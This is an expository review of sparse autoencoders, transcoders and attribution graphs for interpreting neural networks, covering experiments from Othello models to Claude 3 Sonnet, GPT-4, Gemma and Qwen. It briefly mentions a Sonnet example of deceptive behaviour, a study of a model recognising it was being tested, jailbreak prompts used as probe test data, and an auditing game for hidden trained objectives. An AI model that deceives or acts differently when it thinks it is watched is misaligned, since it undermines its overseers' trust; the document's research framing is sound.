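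In the first layer, 35.8% of the SAE latents matched a tree almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), but in the last layer only 6.8% did. For transcoders, which approximate the MLP layers instead of reconstructing the residual stream, the share fell from 58.1% to 1.8%. Zhang estimates that 13 to 20% of latents had no adequate description among his hand-made questions, so some of the unmatched latents may track properties that he didn't think of. In six experiments, he edited latents and the predicted moves changed, which confirms that the network uses at least those latents. But a tree can combine many conditions, so a near-perfect match doesn't prove that a latent has one simple function.

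A dictionary might also help with a practical task even if its latents don't match a list of known units. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal Othello moves without labels by measuring how much the activations change from one move to the next. This measure had an AUROC of about 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of the best of eight kinds of SAE. The gain is modest, and because it comes from the best of the eight, it may overstate what an SAE chosen in advance would achieve.

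### Known programs and known tasks

There is little evidence from networks compiled from a program, although they seem like an ideal test because the compiler writes the weights and researchers know where every variable is located. A simple compiler gives each variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition for an SAE to undo. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, provides more realistic transformers trained to follow a known algorithm, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that it is designed for circuit discovery and is not directly applicable to SAEs. In such a network, researchers know which components carry out each step, but not the full list of directions inside an activation.

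An ordinary language model also allows a partial test on a narrow task where some of the relevant variables are known. Makelov and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The relevant variables include the names and their order. Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents has the same effect as swapping in an activation from a sentence with a different name or order. Gated and TopK SAEs were competitive with directions learned from labels. This is good evidence that the latents are useful for controlling the task, but they may not match the directions the model uses, since a different set could give the same control.

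### A layer with 512 neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The team, at the AI company Anthropic, had first tried to build networks without superposition by making neuron activity extremely sparse during training, in some cases allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. Many neurons were still polysemantic, because training can favour polysemantic neurons even when there is no superposition. Suppose four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next word, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network predicts one word perfectly and has to guess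 among three the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

They then trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from the ordinary network, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They mostly studied the SAE with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. No neuron matched this latent, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages.

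To check whether such cases were typical, one team member rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater used examples from across the range of activation strengths, because the strongest examples alone can show misleading patterns. The scores reflected how clear and specific an explanation was, and how well it fitted both the inputs and the effects on the next word. These effects are a useful check because the SAE's training did not use them. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons.

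This is strong evidence that the latents were easier to interpret than the neurons, but neurons are a weak baseline and there was only one rater. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions also preserved only 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, so the dictionary left out part of what the layer does.

### Pythia and InceptionV1

Cunningham's group published similar results at about the same time for Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used language models rather than a human rater to write and test explanations, much as O'Neill and colleagues later did. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the latent's actual activity on new text and the activity a model predicted from the explanation.

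They compared SAEs with more baselines than Bricken's team did, including neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA. SAE latents scored highest on average, but their lead shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in the fifth of the smaller model's six layers, and in the last layer the SAEs were barely better than the alternatives. The later latents may be worse, or they may be easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

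The group also tested how latents affect the output. In a task involving names, similar to the one Makelov and colleagues later used, they needed to replace fewer SAE latents than principal components to change the model's behaviour. In a case study, deleting a latent that responded to apostrophes mainly lowered the probability of a following "s". These tests show that some latents affect the output as their descriptions suggest, but the group still had no list of true features to compare the latents with.

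Detailed studies of InceptionV1, an image classifier, had found that its known curve-detecting neurons covered many orientations but left gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on five early layers, with two to eight times as many latents as neurons, and then tested them with artificial curves at different angles. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing angles. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label alone, because the gaps gave reason to expect detectors at those angles before the SAEs were trained.

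Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was an error and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The third latent became weaker and the other two became stronger. We would expect this if the neuron combined two separate features, but it also shows that the split depends on the penalty, and we wouldn't know which penalty to choose without already having some idea of the correct split.

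Gorton presents these as examples and did not test how often SAEs improve on neurons across the network. In the two later layers, she trained each SAE on only one of several parallel branches. Further experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so her SAEs would have missed parts of them. The curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in a single branch, so this matters less for her main result.

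## What happens when dictionary learning is applied to large models?

Dictionary learning still finds many interpretable latents in large language models, and changing a latent often changes the output in the way its label suggests. But even the largest dictionaries lack latents for concepts that the models clearly represent, and lose information that the models use. On practical tasks, simple supervised methods have usually matched or beaten SAEs, but SAEs have done better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

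### How large the dictionaries are

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, roughly 250 times as many as Anthropic's largest SAE for its one-layer model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Each team studied the residual stream at a single layer of its model.

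Some of Sonnet's latents were much more abstract than those in small models. One responded to a misspelt variable name in Python and to similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to misspellings in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues set this latent to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. These effects support the team's interpretation of the latent as representing code errors, which they had based only on the inputs that activated it. The latents were also not simply copies of individual neurons. Of those sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

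Later public collections use smaller dictionaries but cover many more layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from Alibaba's Qwen team. The Qwen3 dictionaries from He and colleagues, also at Alibaba, cover every layer of two smaller models but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter one. He and colleagues also describe Llama Scope, which covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses SAEs trained for the study on one layer. The model's activations were about 34 times as large as usual, so the sparsity penalty needed a much larger weight.

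| Model | Layers | Latents per dictionary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | The middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | Templeton and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | One, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | Gao and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All | 16,000 and 262,000, with up to 1 million at four layers | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | *Qwen-Scope* |
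| gpt-oss-20b | Layer 20 | 16,384 | *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* |

Building one dictionary for a small model is feasible. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports using 116 A100 GPU-hours for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B. At that rate, dictionaries for all 28 layers would take about 3,200 GPU-hours.

Full collections for larger models require far more compute and storage. For the first Gemma Scope, which covered Gemma 2, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as it had used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) write in *Gemma Scope* that these requirements limit research outside industry. The second collection required about 110 petabytes of storage and has more than a trillion parameters in total, according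 to Google DeepMind's blog post *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

### How much of the model's performance survives

The SAEs for Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Researchers test whether the unexplained variance matters by running the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and measuring how much worse it predicts text. A common score compares this drop in performance with the drop from setting the activation to zero, and the GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues consider this score misleading because zeroing the residual stream harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

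"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" proposes another measure, the fraction of pretraining compute recovered. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) If training the original model took compute C, and training a similar model to the higher loss caused by the reconstruction would take only C′, the fraction is C′/C. It was about 10% for GPT-4 when the reconstruction replaced the activations of one layer.

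A made-up example shows how the same reconstruction can score 98% and 10%. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute then has a loss of 2.0 × 10^0.05 = 2.24. If the reconstruction also raises the loss to 2.24, it recovers 10% of the compute. If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 12, the common score is

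(12 − 2.24)/(12 − 2) = 97.6%.

Neither number is the share of the model's computation that the dictionary explains. The compute measure is stricter because, late in pretraining, a lot of extra compute improves the loss only slightly. But that slight improvement may reflect much of what a large model can do that a smaller one can't.

The variance an SAE explains is also a poor predictor of the damage done when its reconstruction replaces the residual stream. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues' SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance at almost every layer, but replacing the residual stream did much more damage in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers. Doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 generally reduced the damage, though it hardly changed the variance explained.

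### Error that a larger dictionary does not remove

Adding latents reduces the reconstruction error, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the share of variance that they left unexplained. With n latents in total and k active on each token, the formula is approximately

0.61 · k^0.26 · n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^−0.085.

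The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the right-hand term does not depend on n. With 128 active latents, going from 1 million to 16 million latents cuts the left-hand term from about 0.10 to 0.05, while the right-hand term stays at 0.18. The unexplained share falls from 28% to 23%, and on this formula 18% would remain even with an unlimited number of latents. Allowing more active latents lowers this minimum slowly, from about 20% with 32 active latents to 18% with 128.

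The floor is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues had not been sure there would be one, but including it made the formula fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain noise, or structure other than a sparse sum of directions. We can't tell from the formula what the missing part is. If it is noise that later layers ignore, a dictionary can leave it out without losing any units. If it consists of features that a single direction can't represent, or that a one-step encoder can't extract, the dictionary is missing real units.

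### Rare concepts and the unknown number of features

Templeton and colleagues searched their dictionaries for latents specific to individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Common concepts usually had their own latent and rare concepts usually did not. A concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that still activate). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have that chance. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

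Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may still contain information about the others, because a combination of latents can identify something that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City, but a researcher looking for a single New York City latent would not find one.

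Finding rarer concepts quickly takes much more compute. The compute for training an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training tokens. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, tokens must grow in proportion to latents, so compute grows with the square of the number of latents. Finding concepts ten times rarer would then take a hundred times the compute. Gao and colleagues measured slightly slower growth with their GPT-4 SAEs. The number of tokens needed before the SAEs stopped improving rose as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents took about 45 times the compute. They note that this trend can't continue forever, because each latent would eventually get almost no training examples.

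Nobody knows how many features there are to find. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they have found orders of magnitude fewer than exist, and that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. They also question whether "all the features" is a sensible target. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents.

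We also can't tell from standard scores whether a dictionary was trained on enough data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. In one configuration, the labelling score rose only from 0.66 to 0.68, and the common loss score stayed at about 0.97. A rare concept could be absent from 5 million tokens, and scores that barely change are unlikely to reflect its absence. These SAEs had nearly 2,000 active latents per token, so sparser dictionaries might behave differently.

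### Dead latents in wide dictionaries

At the end of training, about 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary for Sonnet, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. As a result, the largest had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only a little more than four times as many live ones. This problem looks fixable, since only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead. *Qwen-Scope*, which uses Gao and colleagues' extra loss for dead latents, reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs, though these are much smaller.

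Both large-scale teams counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. A working latent that activates once in 34 million tokens on average has about a 75% chance of not activating on that sample, so some of the latents counted as dead in the widest dictionary may work but activate rarely.

### Errors across many layers

The 10% figure for GPT-4 comes from replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction. Describing the whole model in terms of latents would mean doing this at many layers, and each SAE after the first would receive activations altered by earlier reconstructions, which are unlike those it was trained on. As a rough illustration, if each reconstruction preserved 90% of the useful information that reached it, ten in a row would preserve 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The real loss could be smaller if some of the errors have little effect on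 later layers, or larger if the SAEs reconstruct the altered activations poorly.

Separate dictionaries also capture features poorly when the model builds them up over several layers. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features in large models are spread out this way. A residual-stream SAE can combine the contributions from earlier layers, but it misses whatever later layers add.

McDougall and colleagues trained some dictionaries on several layers together. In the simplest implementation, compute and parameter count both grow with the square of the number of layers, because each layer's latents need connections to all later layers. They used faster code to reduce the growth in compute to roughly linear, but the parameter count still grew quadratically. They trained transcoders across all layers only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

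### Labelling and checking millions of latents

Checking one label carefully takes many examples. Templeton and colleagues picked four latents whose meanings seemed straightforward. For each one, they had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the latent. The labels fitted the strongest activations very well and the weaker ones less well. Repeating the check for all 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary would take about 12 billion ratings.

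Even those ratings would miss labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits all of those examples, but the unit is inactive on most other uses of the word. Catching this mistake requires testing the label on text where the unit is inactive, which they call extremely expensive when GPT-4 makes the predictions. They used a cheaper program that describes units by short patterns of tokens, but such patterns can't express abstract concepts. They also write that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

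An average score over latents can also give too little weight to the ones that matter most. Suppose a dictionary has 100 latents that are each active on half of all tokens and 10,000 that are each active on 0.5%. Each group contributes an average of 50 active latents per token, but the frequent ones make up only about 1% of a random sample of latents. In their 2025 report on whether SAEs are useful in practice, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tried weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

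For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty that can eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post had objected to an earlier version of this penalty, arguing that frequent latents might represent real features that take several dimensions. Splitting them up could then improve the labelling scores while making the dictionary a worse description of the model. One of the developers agreed that this was plausible.

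A high labelling score is weak evidence. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had either their directions or their activation patterns constrained to random values. On real language model activations, the partly random versions were as interpretable as the fully trained ones.

### Probing tests

Some researchers have instead asked whether SAEs help with tasks that people already care about. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The test prompts included harmless prompts that looked harmful and new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request. They expected that a classifier using only a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns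 in the training data.

The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A classifier using a single latent could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes across many datasets under difficult conditions. The probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. The post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness on such tasks. The team had repeatedly found promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they looked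 harder for a good alternative.

Researchers disagree about whether these failures are evidence against treating the latents as units. Commenting on Smith and colleagues' post, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes. He thought the experiments mostly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Another commenter pointed out that a model might use a concept close but not identical to harmful intent. A latent for that concept would then do worse on the benchmark than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though it would describe the model better. A researcher on the project replied that such a large gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts.

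In another experiment, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents it could draw on. On the new prompts, this probe was also significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, so the dictionary had lost relevant information, whether or not harmful intent is one of the model's own concepts. This result is more direct evidence about the dictionary's quality than the sparse probes' failure, which could reflect bad latents, a mismatch between the model's concepts and the benchmark's, or simply the advantage of training on labels.

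### Steering tests

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or by setting a latent to a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum value, and Sonnet described itself as the bridge. For several concepts, they also compared latents with directions computed by subtracting activations on a few negative examples from activations on a few positive ones. In most cases, only the latents steered the model as expected.

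With more labelled data, simple methods look better. Smith and colleagues cite negative results for SAEs from Wu and colleagues on steering and from Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of a topic. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind draws on an Anthropic study of whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

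These comparisons mostly concern convenience. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train, but it then provides millions of directions, and finding a relevant one may take only one or a few prompts. A supervised direction takes little compute but needs new examples for every concept. A latent that steers worse than a supervised direction may still match something the model uses, and a latent that steers well isn't necessarily one of the model's own units.

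### Auditing and finding unknown concepts

The advantage of SAEs is clearest when researchers don't know what to look for. Smith and colleagues' SAEs revealed accidental differences between their harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team cleaned up the data before comparing the methods, which also helped the ordinary probes, since they might otherwise have relied on the same differences. Templeton and colleagues had not expected a latent for internal conflict to matter in an example where Sonnet behaved deceptively, so they would not have trained a probe for it.

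But other methods can also find surprises. Kantamneni and colleagues identified misleading patterns in datasets about as well without SAEs. Marks reports a similar result from an auditing game, in which investigators look for a hidden objective that other researchers have trained into a model. Searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. He concludes that the task was easier than he had thought. In his view, this makes methods that look inside the model less necessary, but it does not count against SAEs in particular.

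Marks sees more promise in problems where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted concept. He and his colleagues studied a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They looked through the latents the classifier used and deleted the ones related to gender, without any examples that went against the correlation between gender and profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but argues that few other methods could work at all when the concept is less obvious in the text. Someone replied that, in practice, people could probably create the missing data with the effort they would otherwise spend on interpretability.

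The Qwen team has put SAEs to more routine use. When one of its models answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team found a latent for Chinese among the most active ones and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English. *Qwen-Scope* also describes penalising such latents during fine-tuning to reduce language mixing, and activating latents for repetition to generate bad examples for reinforcement learning. A latent can serve these purposes if it controls a behaviour well enough, even if it does not correspond exactly to one feature.

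### How much leading laboratories still use SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals, but it lowered the priority of basic SAE research after the negative results of 2025. Smith and colleagues explained that several practical attempts had failed, the dictionaries had many known defects, and the few successes seemed narrow. No single test had decided the matter. They still expected SAEs to help explore unexplained behaviour.

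The team released Gemma Scope 2 that December, but Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that basic SAE research remained a low priority. McDougall and colleagues say they are less interested in new SAE architectures than in using SAEs to study model behaviour and trace computations across layers. That same month, Nanda described a broader shift from trying to understand models completely towards methods that the team can test on concrete tasks.

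By contrast, Alibaba released two new collections of SAEs in 2026, and its Qwen team experimented with using SAEs to develop its models. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still treat SAEs as a central method but leave open whether they can fully explain a model.

Google DeepMind and Alibaba still use SAEs to explore and adjust models. Neither company's work depends on the latents being the model's true units, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a true set of concepts exists. It is less clear how much Anthropic and OpenAI rely on SAEs in late 2026, because their dictionaries for Sonnet and GPT-4 date from 2024.

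## Can dictionaries show how units compute one another?

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network. To see how one unit computes another, researchers have to connect dictionaries at different places, and training for sparse activations doesn't make those connections sparse. They have tried to fix this by training dictionaries on the model's output, by penalising dense connections, and by replacing whole layers with sparse ones. Replacement has produced the most readable results, including step-by-step accounts of how a commercial language model answered particular prompts. But a replacement can compute the same output differently from the model.

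### Sparse activations, dense connections

Suppose the input to a layer is one of four shapes in one of four colours. The activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and all eight directions are perpendicular to one another. A dictionary with eight latents, one for each colour and each shape, reconstructs the activation exactly with two active latents. A dictionary with sixteen latents, one for each combination (such as "red square"), also reconstructs it exactly, with one active latent.

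Suppose the layer copies its input. With the eight-latent dictionary on both sides, each latent depends only on its counterpart, so there are eight connections. With eight latents before the layer and sixteen after it, each combination depends on a colour and a shape, so there are 32. For a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, there would be 200 connections in the first case and 20,000 in the second. Both dictionaries are sparse and accurate, and ordinary training fits each one separately, so it does not prevent such a mismatch.

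In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik and colleagues compare the problem to reading a computer program. A person can reason about a function with five arguments but can barely reason about one with 32,000, even if every argument has a clear name.

### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, introduced the end-to-end SAE, the variant mentioned earlier that aims to preserve the network's output and not to spend latents on what later layers ignore. Its loss compares outputs instead of activations:

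L = KL(p̂, p) + φ‖z‖₁.

Here p is the model's list of probabilities for the next token, and p̂ is the list it produces when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The second term is the usual sparsity penalty.

This loss lets the SAE change how the later layers arrive at the output. The SAE might rely on an operation that the model normally uses for something else or doesn't use at all. The version that also preserves later activations makes this less likely by adding a term to the loss for the squared differences between the original and altered activations at every later layer.

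Braun and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small. They chose three SAEs, one of each kind, that worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| What the SAE has to match | Active latents per token | Live latents | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation at its own layer | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and all later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

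The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Extra compute doesn't explain their advantage, though, because giving the ordinary SAE twice the data or a larger dictionary made no noticeable difference. Latents from the version that also matched later activations scored at least as well as ordinary latents on automated labelling.

With the SAE trained to match only the output, the model did reach its predictions by a different route. Activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with the ordinary SAE, although the predictions were about equally good. Adding the later activations to the loss mostly removed this difference. But both versions train only one dictionary, at one place in the network. They make it more likely that each latent matters to the output, but they don't limit how many latents in another dictionary it connects to.

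### Penalising the connections

A Jacobian SAE is a pair of TopK SAEs, one on the input x of an MLP and one on its output y. Farnik and colleagues train both together with the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|.

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. Jᵢⱼ is the gradient of output latent i with respect to input latent j, taken through the first decoder, the MLP and the second encoder. Each SAE keeps k latents active, so at most k² entries of J can be nonzero, which is why the penalty is divided by k².

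Computing the whole Jacobian would be impossible in practice. With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it has about a trillion entries. But if k is 32, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token involve latents that are active on both sides, about a million times fewer than the full billion per token. To make all the other entries exactly zero, the path from input latents to output latents begins by applying TopK a second time. This doesn't change any values, but it cuts off the gradient of the inactive latents. The remaining entries have a simple formula,

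J = (W_enc W₂) φ′ (W₁ W_dec),

where W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights and φ′ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function on the current input. W_dec comes from the input SAE and W_enc from the output SAE, with only the active latents included. The formula takes three matrix multiplications, while automatic differentiation would need k backward passes.

Training the pair on Pythia-70m took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so most of the extra time comes from training a second dictionary rather than from the penalty.

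Farnik and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. It produced far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary SAEs. With a moderate penalty, reconstruction was only slightly worse and the latents were about as easy to label. A stronger penalty damaged reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE. Since the penalty could have just made every entry smaller, they also looked at measures that depend mainly on the few largest entries. These measures hardly changed, so the Jacobians had mostly become sparser, not just smaller.

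They also trained the SAEs on models with randomised weights. The Jacobians were much denser than in trained models, and the penalty had less effect. This control is useful because Heap and colleagues had found that ordinary SAEs get similar labelling scores on trained and randomised models. Jacobian sparsity seems to reflect something the model learned, but that doesn't establish that each latent is one of the model's units of computation.

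A gradient describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues tested larger ones. They subtracted 1 from an input latent (the median value was 2.5) and compared the change in an output latent with the change predicted by the gradient. In Pythia-410m, the two were nearly equal for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In most of the exceptions, the gradient was near zero but the output latent changed a lot. It jumped to zero because the input latent had started just above a threshold and fell below it. The result is reassuring for MLPs, but the method doesn't cover attention, so it doesn't answer the concern a reader raised about LIB and attention's softmax.

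Like LIB, Jacobian SAEs are designed to make interactions between layers sparse, but they use an overcomplete dictionary. Their penalty can also identify the right directions in some cases where LIB cannot. In the earlier example, where the next layer computes ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), LIB's average of squared gradients was the same in every direction. If we keep those two outputs but sum absolute gradients instead, the average is 1 when the input directions match a and b and 1.41 when they are rotated by 45 degrees, so a penalty on absolute gradients favours the right pair.

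The method covers only one MLP at a time, and the published version works only on the kind used in GPT-2, whereas most recent language models have gated MLPs. The penalty also applies to each token separately, so a latent with few connections on each token could have many in total if they differ between tokens. The strongest connections were generally interpretable, but some were uninteresting. One linked two latents that both responded to words like "didn" and "couldn" just before the "'t".

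### Transcoders

Jacobian SAEs describe what goes into an MLP and what comes out. A transcoder is a stand-in for the MLP itself. It has the same form and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but its target is the MLP's output instead of its own input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), with W_dec z + b_dec trained to equal MLP(x).

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

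The main advantage of transcoders is that the connections between their latents are easy to calculate. An SAE latent typically corresponds to a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on a latent after the MLP depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder latent writes a fixed direction into the residual stream, and a latent in a later layer reads along another fixed direction. The dot product of these directions is the weight of the direct connection between the two latents. If the weight is 0.3 and the earlier latent has a value of 2, the earlier latent adds 0.6 to the later one, before the later latent's ReLU.

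*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders on a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. An SAE's final error was 3.8 times the transcoder's, and the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher for the transcoder. Learning the layer's whole function can therefore recover its parts better than learning its output alone. The test favours transcoders, though, because the MLP was a sparse layer, unlike an ordinary MLP.

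The weights between latents can be hard to interpret even when they are fixed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that many of the strongest connections of a latent for naming a game led to unrelated latents. Because millions of latents share one residual stream, two latents can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Weighting connections more heavily when their latents are active together made many more of them interpretable. However, this method tends to miss inhibition, because a latent that reliably switches another one off is never active alongside it.

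### Letting a latent write to several layers

Models often repeat a piece of information in layer after layer, perhaps because the residual stream grows and would otherwise drown it out. A separate transcoder for each layer then has a separate latent for every repetition. Ameisen and colleagues avoid much of this with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is

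ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ,

where a(ℓ′) contains the latents that read from layer ℓ′. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder represented them all with latents in layer 1.

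Ameisen and colleagues use the term "replacement model" for a model run with these latents in place of its MLPs. Their largest, for an 18-layer research model, had 10 million latents with about 88 active per token. It chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens would not inflate the score.

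Errors also accumulate in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier performed almost normally when transcoders replaced only its late MLPs, but got worse when they replaced the MLPs in every layer for all parts of the image. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders behaved very similarly there, so the cross-layer transcoders' extra connections mainly made the computation easier to trace.

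Training one takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100 GPU-hours for one with 2 million latents on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,800 for one with 5 million latents on the 9-billion-parameter model.

### How the model gets from Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph shows which latents contributed to one output on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, made using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. One graph traces how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

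To build a graph, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which latents are active at each token.
2. Hold the attention patterns and the model's rescaling factors at their values for this prompt.
3. At each token and layer, add an error node that contains the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The combined system now gives exactly the same output as the model.
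4. Calculate the edges. The edge from latent s to latent t is the value of s times the weight of all the fixed paths from s to t, including those through attention.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, and group latents that play similar roles by hand.

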